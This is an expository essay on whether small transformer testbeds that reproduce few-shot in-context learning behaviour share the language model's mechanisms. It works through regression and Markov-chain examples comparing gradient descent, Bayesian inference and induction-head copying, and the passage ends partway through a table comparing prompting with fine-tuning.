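# Whether a testbed that reproduces few-shot behavior shares the language model's mechanisms

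## What a behavioral match is supposed to show

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Each example, or demonstration, pairs an input with its output, and the prompt ends with a query, an input whose output the model has to supply. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prompt that labels "Subpar acting" Negative and "Beautiful film" Positive, then ends with the query "Amazing". GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that made in-context learning widely known, could often complete such prompts correctly, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of ordinary text.

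Researchers still disagree about how a network uses demonstrations to perform a task. One account is that it performs Bayesian inference, weighing the tasks it saw in training by how well they fit the demonstrations. Another is that it relies on induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A third is that it performs implicit gradient descent, meaning that a single pass through the network computes what a few steps of training on the demonstrations would compute. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, describe the findings as contradictory. They also argue that most of the work uses toy-sized networks or purely synthetic data, which makes its results hard to apply to models trained on real text.

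Those toy-sized networks are testbeds, small models that researchers train on artificial data and study in place of a language model. *When Context Sticks* (2026) uses a common method from Garg and colleagues. The experimenter draws a function f at random, such as a linear one, shows the network a series of pairs x, f(x), and trains it to predict f(x) for the last x. Small networks trained this way learn to predict new linear functions, decision trees and even other small neural networks from examples alone, about as well as estimators designed for each task. Testbeds are attractive because researchers control how the data is generated, so they know what an ideal statistician would predict at every step, which nobody knows for a web page. But the networks have never seen language, and *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points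 out that in most such work they have fewer than six layers.

If a testbed shows the same few-shot behavior as a language model, its builders usually call it realistic and treat its mechanisms as a guide to the language model's. Whether the behavior supports this inference depends on what other mechanisms could produce it.

### Looking inside a transformer

The transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Each layer updates these activations. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the current token's activation. Pythia-1B, a small open model popular in this research, has 16 layers with 8 heads each.

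Ablation disables a part of the network to measure how much the behavior depends on it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) ablates single attention heads. It replaces a head's activation with its average over 10,000 samples of training text, so that the head's output is typical but contains nothing specific to the prompt, and records how far the probability of the correct next token falls. Patching replaces an activation with one from another input, to see what information the activation carries.

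Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, used both tools to study one failure. When all eight demonstrations in a prompt carry the label "cat" and the query describes a dog, Pythia-1B gives "dog" a probability of 0.048, compared with 0.443 when the demonstrations are correctly labeled. Liu copied the attention activations of three layers from the second run into the first, and the probability of "dog" rose to 0.431, so those activations account for nearly all of the difference between the two runs. The ablation results were less clear, which shows that evidence from inside a network also has limits. Zeroing the heads that seemed to push hardest toward "cat" did not restore "dog", and it also hurt performance on the normal prompt.

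### The signatures and their age

A behavioral signature is a regularity in a model's outputs, which anyone can record without opening the network. Four of them commonly serve as grounds for calling a testbed realistic:

- Accuracy rises with the number of demonstrations.
- Accuracy changes when the same demonstrations appear in a different order.
- Predictions lean toward certain labels, such as the most frequent or the most recent in the prompt.
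- Accuracy falls only slightly when random labels replace the correct ones.

The classic reports date from 2021 and 2022 and cover GPT-2, GPT-3 and other models of that generation. Zhao and colleagues reordered four fixed demonstrations for a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and saw accuracy on a sentiment task range from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They attributed much of this variation to label biases. After three positive demonstrations and a final negative one, the model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that order mattered at every model size tested and that a good order for one model did not carry over to another. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. Nearly all the models lost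 between 0 and 5 points when random labels replaced the correct ones. Going beyond eight demonstrations brought little further gain with either kind of label.

Later results are mixed. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros. Average accuracy kept rising until 50 to 100 demonstrations, and shuffling them made little difference. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that the first signature is absent in strong models on mathematical reasoning, where worked examples now mainly set the format of the answer. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a typical standard deviation of about 2 points across orderings, in open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano. This is not directly comparable with the 54-to-93 range,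 which is the gap between the best and worst orderings of one unlucky set. The effect of order is still not negligible, since swapping in entirely different demonstrations produced only a slightly larger spread.

The fourth signature, weak dependence on correct labels, has turned out to be the narrowest. Liu reproduced it on small open models, but then found that identical labels, as in the all-"cat" prompt, push accuracy to 12% or lower in all six models tested. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that random labels also lower the probability LLaMa-2-70B gives to its label predictions across a variety of tasks, an effect that accuracy does not show. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), Mishra, Gupta and colleagues swapped two labels consistently while leaving the demonstration texts alone, and the models' predictions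 moved with the swap. The signature therefore describes only accuracy under random labels, and a testbed that reproduces it has matched the models only in that respect.

### Function, algorithm, circuit

Saying that a testbed "behaves like the language model" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the two networks compute the same input-output function, giving the same answers to the same prompts. A stronger claim is that they run the same algorithm, computing the same intermediate quantities. The strongest claim is that they have the same circuit, meaning that corresponding parts, such as attention heads with the same role, carry out the steps.

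The distinction goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that one can understand any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what representations and steps it uses, and what physical material carries them out. His example was the cash register, which adds. One way to add is to carry digits from right to left, and either gears or a child with a pencil can do this. A circuit in a neural network fits the lowest level only loosely, because it describes a calculation rather than hardware. Still, two networks with the same circuit, in which each part does the same work, also share the algorithm and therefore the function. The reverse doesn't hold, because networks that share a function may use different algorithms, and networks that share an algorithm may have different circuits.

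Matching signatures do not establish even the weakest claim, because a signature only summarizes a function, and many functions have the same summary. For example, two models can both lose two points under random labels, but on entirely different queries.

### What a signature is worth

How far a match should move anyone's opinion is a question of probability. Suppose that before looking at any behavior a researcher gives a 0.3 chance that testbed and language model share a mechanism. Suppose also that the testbed would show some signature with probability 0.9 if they do, and with probability 0.8 if they do not, because most rival mechanisms produce it as well. The testbed shows it. By Bayes' rule the chance of a shared mechanism is now

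(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.325.

The match raises the probability of a shared mechanism by two and a half percentage points. If rival mechanisms would produce the signature with probability only 0.1, the same match raises it to 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79. The testbed resembles the language model equally closely in both cases, but the match is stronger evidence in the second because rival mechanisms are less likely to produce the signature. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signature under a shared mechanism divided by its probability otherwise, is 1.125 in the first case and 9 in the second.

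These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but there is reason to put some familiar signatures nearer 0.8 than 0.1. One is the gain in accuracy from demonstrations. Mishra and colleagues gave language models the training examples most similar to each query, which raised accuracy a good deal on two of their three political-text tasks. They then dropped the language model and took the most common label among those same examples. This vote recovered 74 to 93% of the improvement. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what the model does with its demonstrations, because a method with no neural computation at its final step can produce most of that rise.

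Even within a single model, one accuracy curve can have several explanations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) gave three open models a random walk over a grid whose points were named after fruits, and asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Each demonstration was a walk over a differently labeled grid together with solved questions. Accuracy rose as demonstrations were added, up to 32. Either a better internal map of the grid or better use of that map would have produced this rise, so telling them apart required looking inside the models. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the layout off the activations, recovered the map about equally well with and without demonstrations. With demonstrations, however, the map was in a different part of the activation space, and erasing it harmed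 the predictions more, which suggests that the models were making better use of the map.

Matching several signatures strengthens the evidence only modestly. Four independent ones at 1.125 each would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.3 to about 0.41, and they are unlikely to be independent, because a network that leans toward recent labels will also be sensitive to order. The evidence is weaker still if the builder adjusted the training data until the signature appeared. Almost any mechanism would then have produced it, so the 0.8 probability of a match without a shared mechanism moves toward 1 and the match loses nearly all its value as evidence.

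The same arithmetic applies when a testbed fails to match the language model's behavior. In the classification testbed of *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), accuracy is 78.3% with the network's position signals and 78.2% without them, while shuffling the labels lowers it to 49.6%, which is chance. So this testbed seems to lack both sensitivity to order and indifference to labels. A signature that separates mechanisms well is informative whether or not the testbed shows it. The absence of the weak signature above would lower the probability of shared mechanisms from 0.3 to about 0.18, and the absence of the strong one would lower it to below 0.05.

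### The same problem in psychology

Cognitive psychologists met this difficulty in the 1970s, when they argued over whether people's mental images are picture-like or consist of sentence-like descriptions. In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), John Anderson showed that reaction times and errors could not settle the question, because a theory always combines a representation with a process that operates on it. For example, a theory in which a process rotates pictures can be converted into one that uses descriptions. Each picture is replaced by its own description, and the rotation is replaced by a process that translates the description back into a picture, rotates it, and translates the result into a description. The new theory predicts the same answers. Critics objected that the translation takes time and that the new theory merely contains the original one,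 which is a fair complaint about plausibility. Anderson concluded that the dispute would stay open without decisive physiological data.

James Townsend had found a less contrived case. In a memory-search experiment, people hold a few digits in mind and say whether a new digit is among them, and each extra digit adds roughly 40 milliseconds to the response. Townsend showed that this result could come from a parallel search as well as from a search through the list one item at a time. If a serial process finishes items at random times but at a constant average rate, a parallel process can match it by working on all items at once with the same total capacity and shifting the capacity of each finished item to those that remain. Both processes then finish items at the same rate at every moment, so their total times have the same distribution, and more data from the same experiment could not distinguish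 them.

A different experiment could distinguish serial from parallel processing, and Townsend spent much of his later career on such designs. The experimenter makes each of two items easier to process, first separately and then together. If a serial process must finish both items, the time savings add up, but if a parallel process must wait for both, easing one saves little while the other is still slow. The identifiability problem therefore applies to a particular set of observations, and measuring a better-chosen behavior sometimes solves it.

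### The case for staying with behavior

For many purposes, a testbed doesn't need to share the language model's mechanism. Someone who wants to know whether twenty demonstrations will beat ten on a given kind of task needs only the curve of performance against number of demonstrations, and a testbed that reliably reproduces that curve is useful whatever its mechanism. Behavior is also all that outsiders can observe in most leading models, because ablation and patching require access to the weights. Zhao and colleagues, for example, studied GPT-3 using only the output probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned. Behavioral tests are also easy to run at scale, and de Wynter's main results comprise 1.89 million predictions per model.

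Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, defend behavioral testing while acknowledging that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. They borrow the term equifinality for this problem and give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They propose changing the situation until the strategies produce different behavior. They cite work on simulated walking robots, in which a plain oscillator that ignores its sensors scored competitively with learned controllers on standard benchmarks. When noise was added to the sensors, the learned controllers degraded sharply, while the oscillator kept working. The audit by Mishra and colleagues applies the same idea to language models. Normally a category's written definition and its familiar name point to the same answer, so accuracy cannot show which one a model follows. Mishra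 and colleagues therefore attached each definition to the wrong name. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B then followed the definition in about 11% of cases and kept to the original labeling in 56%. Unlike a plain accuracy score, this result has a likelihood ratio that helps distinguish the two explanations, and the test needs no access to the weights. It does not identify the algorithm, since many procedures would favor the familiar name.

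The case for relying on a behavioral match alone is weakest where a testbed would be most useful, in forecasting what a language model will do on untried prompts. The match is enough for prompts already compared, but forecasts for new ones depend on the two networks continuing to agree, and a shared mechanism is the main reason to expect that they will. In Liu's experiments with Qwen3-8B, an open model, accuracy on dog descriptions was still 42% when seven of the eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", but zero when all eight were. A testbed chosen because it tolerates random labels gives no evidence that this drop will happen unless it tolerates them for the same reason as the language model.

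## One prompt on which three mechanisms give the same answer

Linear regression prompts are small enough to work through by hand, and two demonstrations suffice to make three mechanisms agree. In such a prompt each input x is a list of numbers and each label y is a single number. A hidden list of weights w connects them: multiply every entry of x by the matching weight, add the products, and the result is y, perhaps with some noise. Mathematicians call this sum the dot product and write it w·x. The prompt is:

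- x₁ = (1, 0), with label y₁ = 2
- x₂ = (0, 1), with label y₂ = −1
- query q = (0.6, 0.8), with no label

### Three routes to 0.32

Gradient descent starts with a guess at w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error on the demonstrations fastest. Let the error be half the sum of the squared differences between w·x and y. At w = (0, 0), that direction is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label: 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (2, −1). One step with a learning rate of 0.8 gives w = (1.6, −0.8), so the predicted label is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.

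Bayesian inference begins with a prior, here that each weight comes from a bell curve centered on zero. It then averages over all possible weights according to how probable the demonstrations make them. If the noise in the labels also follows a bell curve, the average (the posterior mean) is the w that minimizes

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ|w|²

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Statisticians call this ridge regression. As Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, note, λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior, so noisier labels pull the weights more strongly toward zero. Take λ = 0.25. The first demonstration involves only the first weight, which therefore minimizes (2 − w₁)² + 0.25w₁², and the solution is 2/1.25 = 1.6. The second weight is −1/1.25 = −0.8 by the same reasoning. These are the weights from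 the gradient step, so the prediction is again 0.32.

Copying requires no weights. An induction head relies on a repeated token, but a regression query rarely repeats an earlier input exactly, so the natural counterpart copies every label in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query. If similarity is measured by the dot product, it is 0.6 for the first input and 0.8 for the second. The sum of the scaled labels is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 0.32.

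The agreement comes from the inputs, which are orthonormal: each has length one, and they are at right angles to each other. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X, the first two methods compute

one gradient step: w = η Xᵀy

posterior mean: w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where η is the learning rate. The matrix XᵀX records how the inputs overlap. For two orthonormal inputs in two dimensions it equals the identity matrix I, so the inverse amounts to dividing by 1 + λ, and the two formulas agree whenever η = 1/(1 + λ). That is why a rate of 0.8 goes with a λ of 0.25. The choice looks contrived, but training would lead to it as well. The posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error, so a network trained on orthonormal prompts with this much noise does best with a scaling of 0.8, whichever of the three methods it uses.

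### Correlated inputs break the tie

Changing the second input to (0.6, 0.8) makes the inputs overlap, with a dot product of 0.6 instead of 0. The labels stay the same, and the query is now (0, 1). Multiplying each input by its label and adding the results now gives (1.4, −0.8), so one gradient step gives w = (1.12, −0.64) and predicts −0.64. Linear copying also predicts −0.64, because the query has similarity 0 to the first input and 0.8 to the second, and 0.8 × 0.8 × (−1) = −0.64. The posterior mean is about (1.36, −1.63), which predicts −1.63. Gradient descent run to convergence ends at (2, −2.75), the only weights that fit both demonstrations exactly.

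| Method | Orthonormal inputs | Correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, rate 0.8 | 0.32 | −0.64 |
| Linear copying, scaled by 0.8 | 0.32 | −0.64 |
| Posterior mean, λ = 0.25 | 0.32 | −1.63 |
| Gradient descent to convergence | 0.40 | −2.75 |

The predictions now differ because the first demonstration affects the interpretation of the second. The first demonstration implies a first weight of 2, which contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the second label. That label is −1, so the second weight has to account for the remaining −2.2, which makes it −2.2/0.8 = −2.75. One gradient step and linear copying handle each demonstration separately, so they don't make this correction. Ridge regression does, but it also shrinks the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this shrinkage as a control on both noise and collinearity (overlapping inputs).

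The posterior mean is also a weighted sum of labels, −0.40 × y₁ + 0.83 × y₂. Its weight on y₁ is not zero, even though the first input has no similarity to the query. An experimenter can therefore test for this difference without looking inside the network, by raising y₁ from 2 to 3 and checking whether the prediction changes. Under linear copying it stays at −0.64, while the posterior mean falls to −2.03 and the exact fit to −3.50.

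One output on one prompt still proves little, because gradient descent has an adjustable rate and number of steps. Two steps at a rate of 0.93 also predict −1.63 on the correlated prompt. But the same setting gives 0.40 rather than 0.32 on the orthonormal prompt, so the two prompts together distinguish gradient descent from the posterior mean, though either one alone might not.

Akyürek and colleagues chose test prompts on which learning rules disagree. The inputs had eight dimensions, so with fewer than eight demonstrations many different weights fit the data perfectly. One-layer transformers came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Transformers with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more layers came closest to least squares, the exact fit with the smallest weights. These prompts still could not separate least squares from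 the posterior mean or from gradient descent run to convergence. The labels in this comparison had no noise, and the posterior mean approaches the least-squares weights as noise shrinks to zero. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the same weights.

### One formula with two readings

No prompt can separate one gradient step from linear copying. Their predictions are

one gradient step: (η Σ yᵢxᵢ)·q

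linear copying: η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q)

and the second is the first with the brackets moved. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1 for every output on every prompt. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) gives a more general version, in which any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to attention over its stored training examples. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed an attention layer that performs one gradient step, and they acknowledge that such a layer also performs kernel smoothing, the statistician's term for combining labels by similarity.

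The remaining difference is in the intermediate quantities. In the gradient order, the network computes the weights (1.12, −0.64) before any query arrives and no longer needs the demonstrations afterward. In the copying order, it computes the similarities 0 and 0.8, which it can't do until the query arrives, so it has to keep every demonstration available. With a thousand demonstrations in two dimensions, the gradient order stores two numbers and the copying order stores three thousand. A researcher with access to the activations could look for the weights at positions before the query, then patch them into a prompt without demonstrations and check whether the predictions change to match.

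Even this criterion may not distinguish the two mechanisms in von Oswald and colleagues' layer. The layer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax described below, so software can carry out its multiplications in either order. The mechanism the layer uses might then depend on the order a programmer chose rather than on anything the network learned.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar gap in their result in *Learning without training*. They prove that a transformer block reading a prompt gives the same output as one with altered weights and no prompt, and they call the weight change implicit because the hardware never performs it. They also point out that any sequence of additive weight changes counts as gradient descent on some loss. A claim that a network performs gradient descent is therefore informative only if the loss is specified in advance, for example as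 the squared error on the demonstrations.

There may be no general answer to whether two such procedures are the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that the answer depends on what one wants to do with them. They describe two programs that feed the output of one function into another. The first stores the whole intermediate result, while the second recomputes each character whenever it needs one. The first is faster and the second uses less memory, but for some applications neither difference matters.

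By that standard, someone forecasting outputs can treat one gradient step and linear copying as the same mechanism, but someone predicting the effect of an ablation cannot. The two also lead to different predictions for deeper networks, because a second gradient step corrects errors left by the first, while repeating the same copying would not. Von Oswald and colleagues defend the gradient reading on these grounds, arguing that the smoothing view comes from looking at only one layer. If they are right about deeper networks, a second step at the same rate moves the prediction on the correlated prompt from −0.64 to −1.38, and outputs can again help distinguish the mechanisms.

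### What the softmax changes

Attention heads in ordinary transformers, including induction heads, pass their similarity scores through a softmax, which turns each score s into a positive weight proportional to e^(βs) and makes the weights add up to one. The head therefore returns a weighted average of the labels instead of a scaled sum. A larger β concentrates the weight on the best matches. On the orthonormal prompt with β = 1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55 and the prediction is 0.35, close enough to 0.32 to look the same in a noisy measurement. With β = 10 the prediction is −0.64, and as β grows further it approaches −1, the label of the most similar input.

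The correlated prompt is again more revealing. On it, the softmax head predicts −0.07 with β = 1 and almost exactly −1 with β = 10. It cannot reach −1.63 at any β, because an average of the labels never lies outside their range, although a later part of the network could rescale it. Reversing the sign of the query is also a good test. On the orthonormal prompt, it changes the prediction from 0.32 to −0.32 under all three of the original methods, but raises the softmax average with β = 1 from 0.35 to 0.65.

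Several softmax heads together can approximate a gradient step. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax networks on prompts with 40 random demonstrations. Each trained head took a softmax average of the labels and multiplied it by a learned scale. In networks with two or more heads, β and the scale were both positive in some heads and both negative in others. The curved parts of the heads' responses largely canceled, and the networks' errors closely tracked those of one gradient step.

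That match depends partly on the prompts being long and random. Expanding the formula for small β shows that two opposite heads weight each label by its input's similarity to the query minus the average similarity. Over 40 random inputs this average is usually small, so subtracting it hardly matters, but in the orthonormal prompt above, with two demonstrations, it is 0.7. With the values that He and colleagues report for two heads, roughly ±0.13 for β and ±3.5 for the scale, the prediction on that prompt is −0.14. Without the subtraction it would be positive, at 0.18.

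According to *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023), the output of a softmax attention layer also equals the prediction of a model trained by gradient descent, if that model's inputs are suitably transformed.

### The same comparison with tokens

Language consists of discrete tokens, so a closer analogue is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. Suppose there are C possible tokens, and the current token has occurred N times before, with token B coming next n of those times. An induction head that attends equally to each token that came right after those occurrences predicts B with probability n/N, the raw frequency.

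A Bayesian predictor also needs a prior over the unknown probabilities. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which acts as if every possible continuation had already occurred α times. The posterior predictive, meaning the prediction averaged over all the chains that could have produced the sequence, is then the smoothed frequency

(n + α) / (N + Cα)

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula for Markov chains, and *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) shows that it minimizes expected prediction loss under this prior.

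With ten tokens, α = 1, and B following in 5 of 8 earlier cases, copying gives 5/8 = 0.625 and Bayesian inference gives 6/18 ≈ 0.333. With 500 of 800 cases, the predictions are 0.625 and 501/810 ≈ 0.619, a difference that would be hard to detect in most experiments. The gap also shrinks for tokens that have never followed the current one. Copying gives each of them 0 in both contexts, while Bayesian inference gives 0.056 in the short context and 0.001 in the long one.

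The smoothed frequency is a weighted average of the raw frequency and 1/C, with a weight of Cα/(N + Cα) on 1/C. This weight is 56% at N = 8 and 1.2% at N = 800, so the gap between the raw and smoothed frequencies shrinks as N grows. The weight also rises with C, the number of possible tokens. Edelman and colleagues worked mainly with chains of two or three states, for which 5 of 8 smooths only to 0.60 or 0.55. If the raw frequency equals 1/C, as 1 in 10 does here, the two methods agree at any length.

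Copying and Bayesian inference can even give exactly the same answer. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) considers an induction head that can also attend to a start-of-sequence marker, which many language models have. Suppose the marker represents an even spread over all tokens and receives Cα times as much attention as a single match. In the example, the eight matches count for 8 and the marker for 10, so B receives (5 + 10 × 0.1)/18 = 6/18, which is the Bayesian answer. The answers also agree for every other count. The paper's small transformers came close to the Bayesian predictions at all lengths when trained with such a marker. Those trained without it smoothed their counts instead by spreading some attention to contexts that matched only in part.

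The test can therefore rule out this Bayesian rule but cannot confirm it. A network that predicts 0.625 after 5 of 8 cases is not using the rule, but a network that predicts 0.333 may well be using an induction head. In Marr's terms, the smoothed frequency is a function, and the induction head is a circuit that can compute it.

### Which prompts discriminate

Short contexts and correlated inputs make these mechanisms easier to tell apart. Repeating the correlated regression prompt shows that the two properties reveal different things. If each demonstration appears 100 times, the data overwhelm the prior, and the posterior mean moves from −1.63 to −2.73, almost as far as the exact fit at −2.75. One gradient step, with its rate divided by 100 to compensate, still predicts −0.64, and so does linear copying. A long context therefore hides whether a network uses a prior, but it hides whether the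 network corrects for overlap among the demonstrations only if the inputs are also uncorrelated.

Training can hide the overlap too. In experiments by He and colleagues, all inputs came from one correlated distribution, and the networks learned weights that adjust the gradient step for that correlation. On long prompts from the same distribution, such a step comes close to the posterior mean without comparing demonstrations with one another. A test of whether a network makes that comparison has to use inputs whose correlations differ from those in training.

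For tokens, the prior's weight depends on how many times the current token has occurred, and that count can be small even in a long context. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on ten-state chains of up to 256 steps. A 256-step chain visits each state about 26 times on average, so with α = 1 the prior would still carry 28% of the weight at the end. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most words in a prompt occur once or twice, so the choice of prior largely determines the prediction.

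## Gradient descent: from regression models to language models

The claim that language models learn from a prompt by gradient descent started with regression models. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed an attention layer that performs a gradient step, then trained attention layers to see whether training would find the same weights. They went on to propose that language models work in a similar way. The evidence is strong for a single trained layer but much weaker for language models.

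### The weights of a gradient step

An attention layer has four weight matrices. The key and query matrices determine how similar two tokens are, the value matrix determines what a token passes on, and the projection matrix determines how this changes the receiving token's activation. In the construction, each token holds a demonstration's input and label side by side. The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label, so the similarity of two tokens is the dot product of their inputs. The value matrix computes the error that a set of starting weights makes on the demonstration. The projection matrix multiplies the sum of these errors, weighted by similarity, by the learning rate divided by the number of demonstrations.

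On the orthonormal prompt from the previous section, starting weights of zero predict 0 for both demonstrations, so the errors are −2 and 1. The layer multiplies them by the similarities 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results and scales the sum by 0.8, which gives −0.32. Reversing the sign gives the earlier prediction of 0.32. The layer also changes the demonstrations' labels from 2 and −1 to 0.4 and −0.2. These are the errors that remain after one step, and a second layer can process them in the same way.

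Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on noiseless regression problems with ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new problems, the layer's predictions and their sensitivity to the query almost matched those of one gradient descent step. Different algorithms could have produced this match, so they also tested inputs outside the training range, where the layer's errors grew just as those of gradient descent did. Finally, they compared the weights, which gives evidence about the circuit as well as the outputs. After one correction for scale, the trained matrices visibly matched those constructed to implement a gradient step, and a layer that used the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss.

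The restricted architecture explains much of the match. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that a transformer of this kind performs best when it carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient before the step. A well-trained layer would therefore almost certainly learn to do this.

More realistic networks matched gradient descent less closely. Five-layer networks did better than five gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with GD++, a variant of gradient descent that gives each step its own learning rate and a second adjustable number to correct for overlap among the inputs. Averaging trained and constructed weights no longer worked for these networks. A single softmax attention layer did not match gradient descent at all. When inputs and labels arrived as separate tokens, which is closer to ordinary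 text, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because the first layer was used to copy each label next to its input.

Von Oswald and colleagues still hypothesized that in-context learning in language models emerges through similar mechanisms, but they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### Other algorithms in the same testbed

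Deeper networks trained on the same kind of regression may not use gradient descent either. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on up to 40 demonstrations with 20-dimensional inputs. They fitted a new readout to each layer to get predictions from it, then found how many steps of a known algorithm gave the most similar predictions. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to make the same progress, including hundreds of steps to match some single layers.

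Newton's method, in the iterative form used here, improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX:

M ← 2M − MSM

Each iteration of Newton's method squares the remaining error, whereas each gradient step multiplies it by a fixed factor. If M starts as the learning rate times the identity matrix, k iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps. On the correlated prompt from the previous section, with a learning rate of 0.8, both methods move from −0.64 toward −2.75. Gradient descent reaches −1.38, −2.11 and −2.61 after two, four and eight steps, and Newton's method reaches the same values after one, two and three iterations. Because both methods approach the same final prediction, we can distinguish them only by their progress per layer.

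Fu and colleagues also used inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the other half. The network still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, far more than 12 layers could perform at one step each.

BFGS, another fast algorithm, tracked the layers in much the same way as Newton's method. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method (one that uses the curvature of the error), not that it runs Newton's method specifically. They also mention a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method and reach similar speeds. GD++ corrects for curvature too, so the disagreement is partly about how much one can add to gradient descent and still usefully call it that. The readouts show what one can decode from each layer, which may differ from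 what later layers use.

Proofs about what transformers can do don't settle which method they use, because such proofs exist for both Newton's method and gradient descent. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k Newton iterations. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends second-order methods to logistic regression, which predicts probabilities. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that multi-layer transformers can perform several steps of gradient descent from any starting weights.

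Networks can learn the regression task even without attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which take in the whole prompt as one long list of numbers, and MLP-Mixers, which alternate between combining information across positions and within them. With eight-dimensional inputs and enough training compute, both came about as close as transformers to the error of the best possible ridge regression. As the number of regression weight vectors in the training data grew, both also switched, as transformers do, from relying on memorized vectors to inferring new ones from the prompt. Transformers switched with somewhat fewer vectors.

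So neither near-optimal accuracy nor this switch is good evidence that attention performs a gradient step. Accuracy on longer prompts is slightly better evidence, because the plain MLPs failed beyond 26 demonstrations, though the Mixers stayed near the optimum. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, also learned the task, but less accurately. It did better on recent demonstrations than on early ones, much like gradient descent that processes one demonstration at a time, so a different architecture may arrive at a different algorithm for the same task.

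### Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the claim to pretrained language models. Starting from the equivalence between linear attention and gradient descent described in the previous section, they interpreted in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning of the language model itself. Von Oswald and colleagues had instead used gradient descent to mean training a small regression model whose weights exist only in the activations.

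To test the idea, Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks with up to 32 demonstrations. They compared prompting with actual fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, one step per demonstration and in the same order, changing only the key and value matrices. The averages for the smaller model were:

| Measure | Prompting vs. fine-tuning | Baseline |
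|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 85.6% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.002 (random changes) |
| Similarity of attention weights within the query | 0.442 | 0.338 (before fine-tuning) |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.000 (random weights) |

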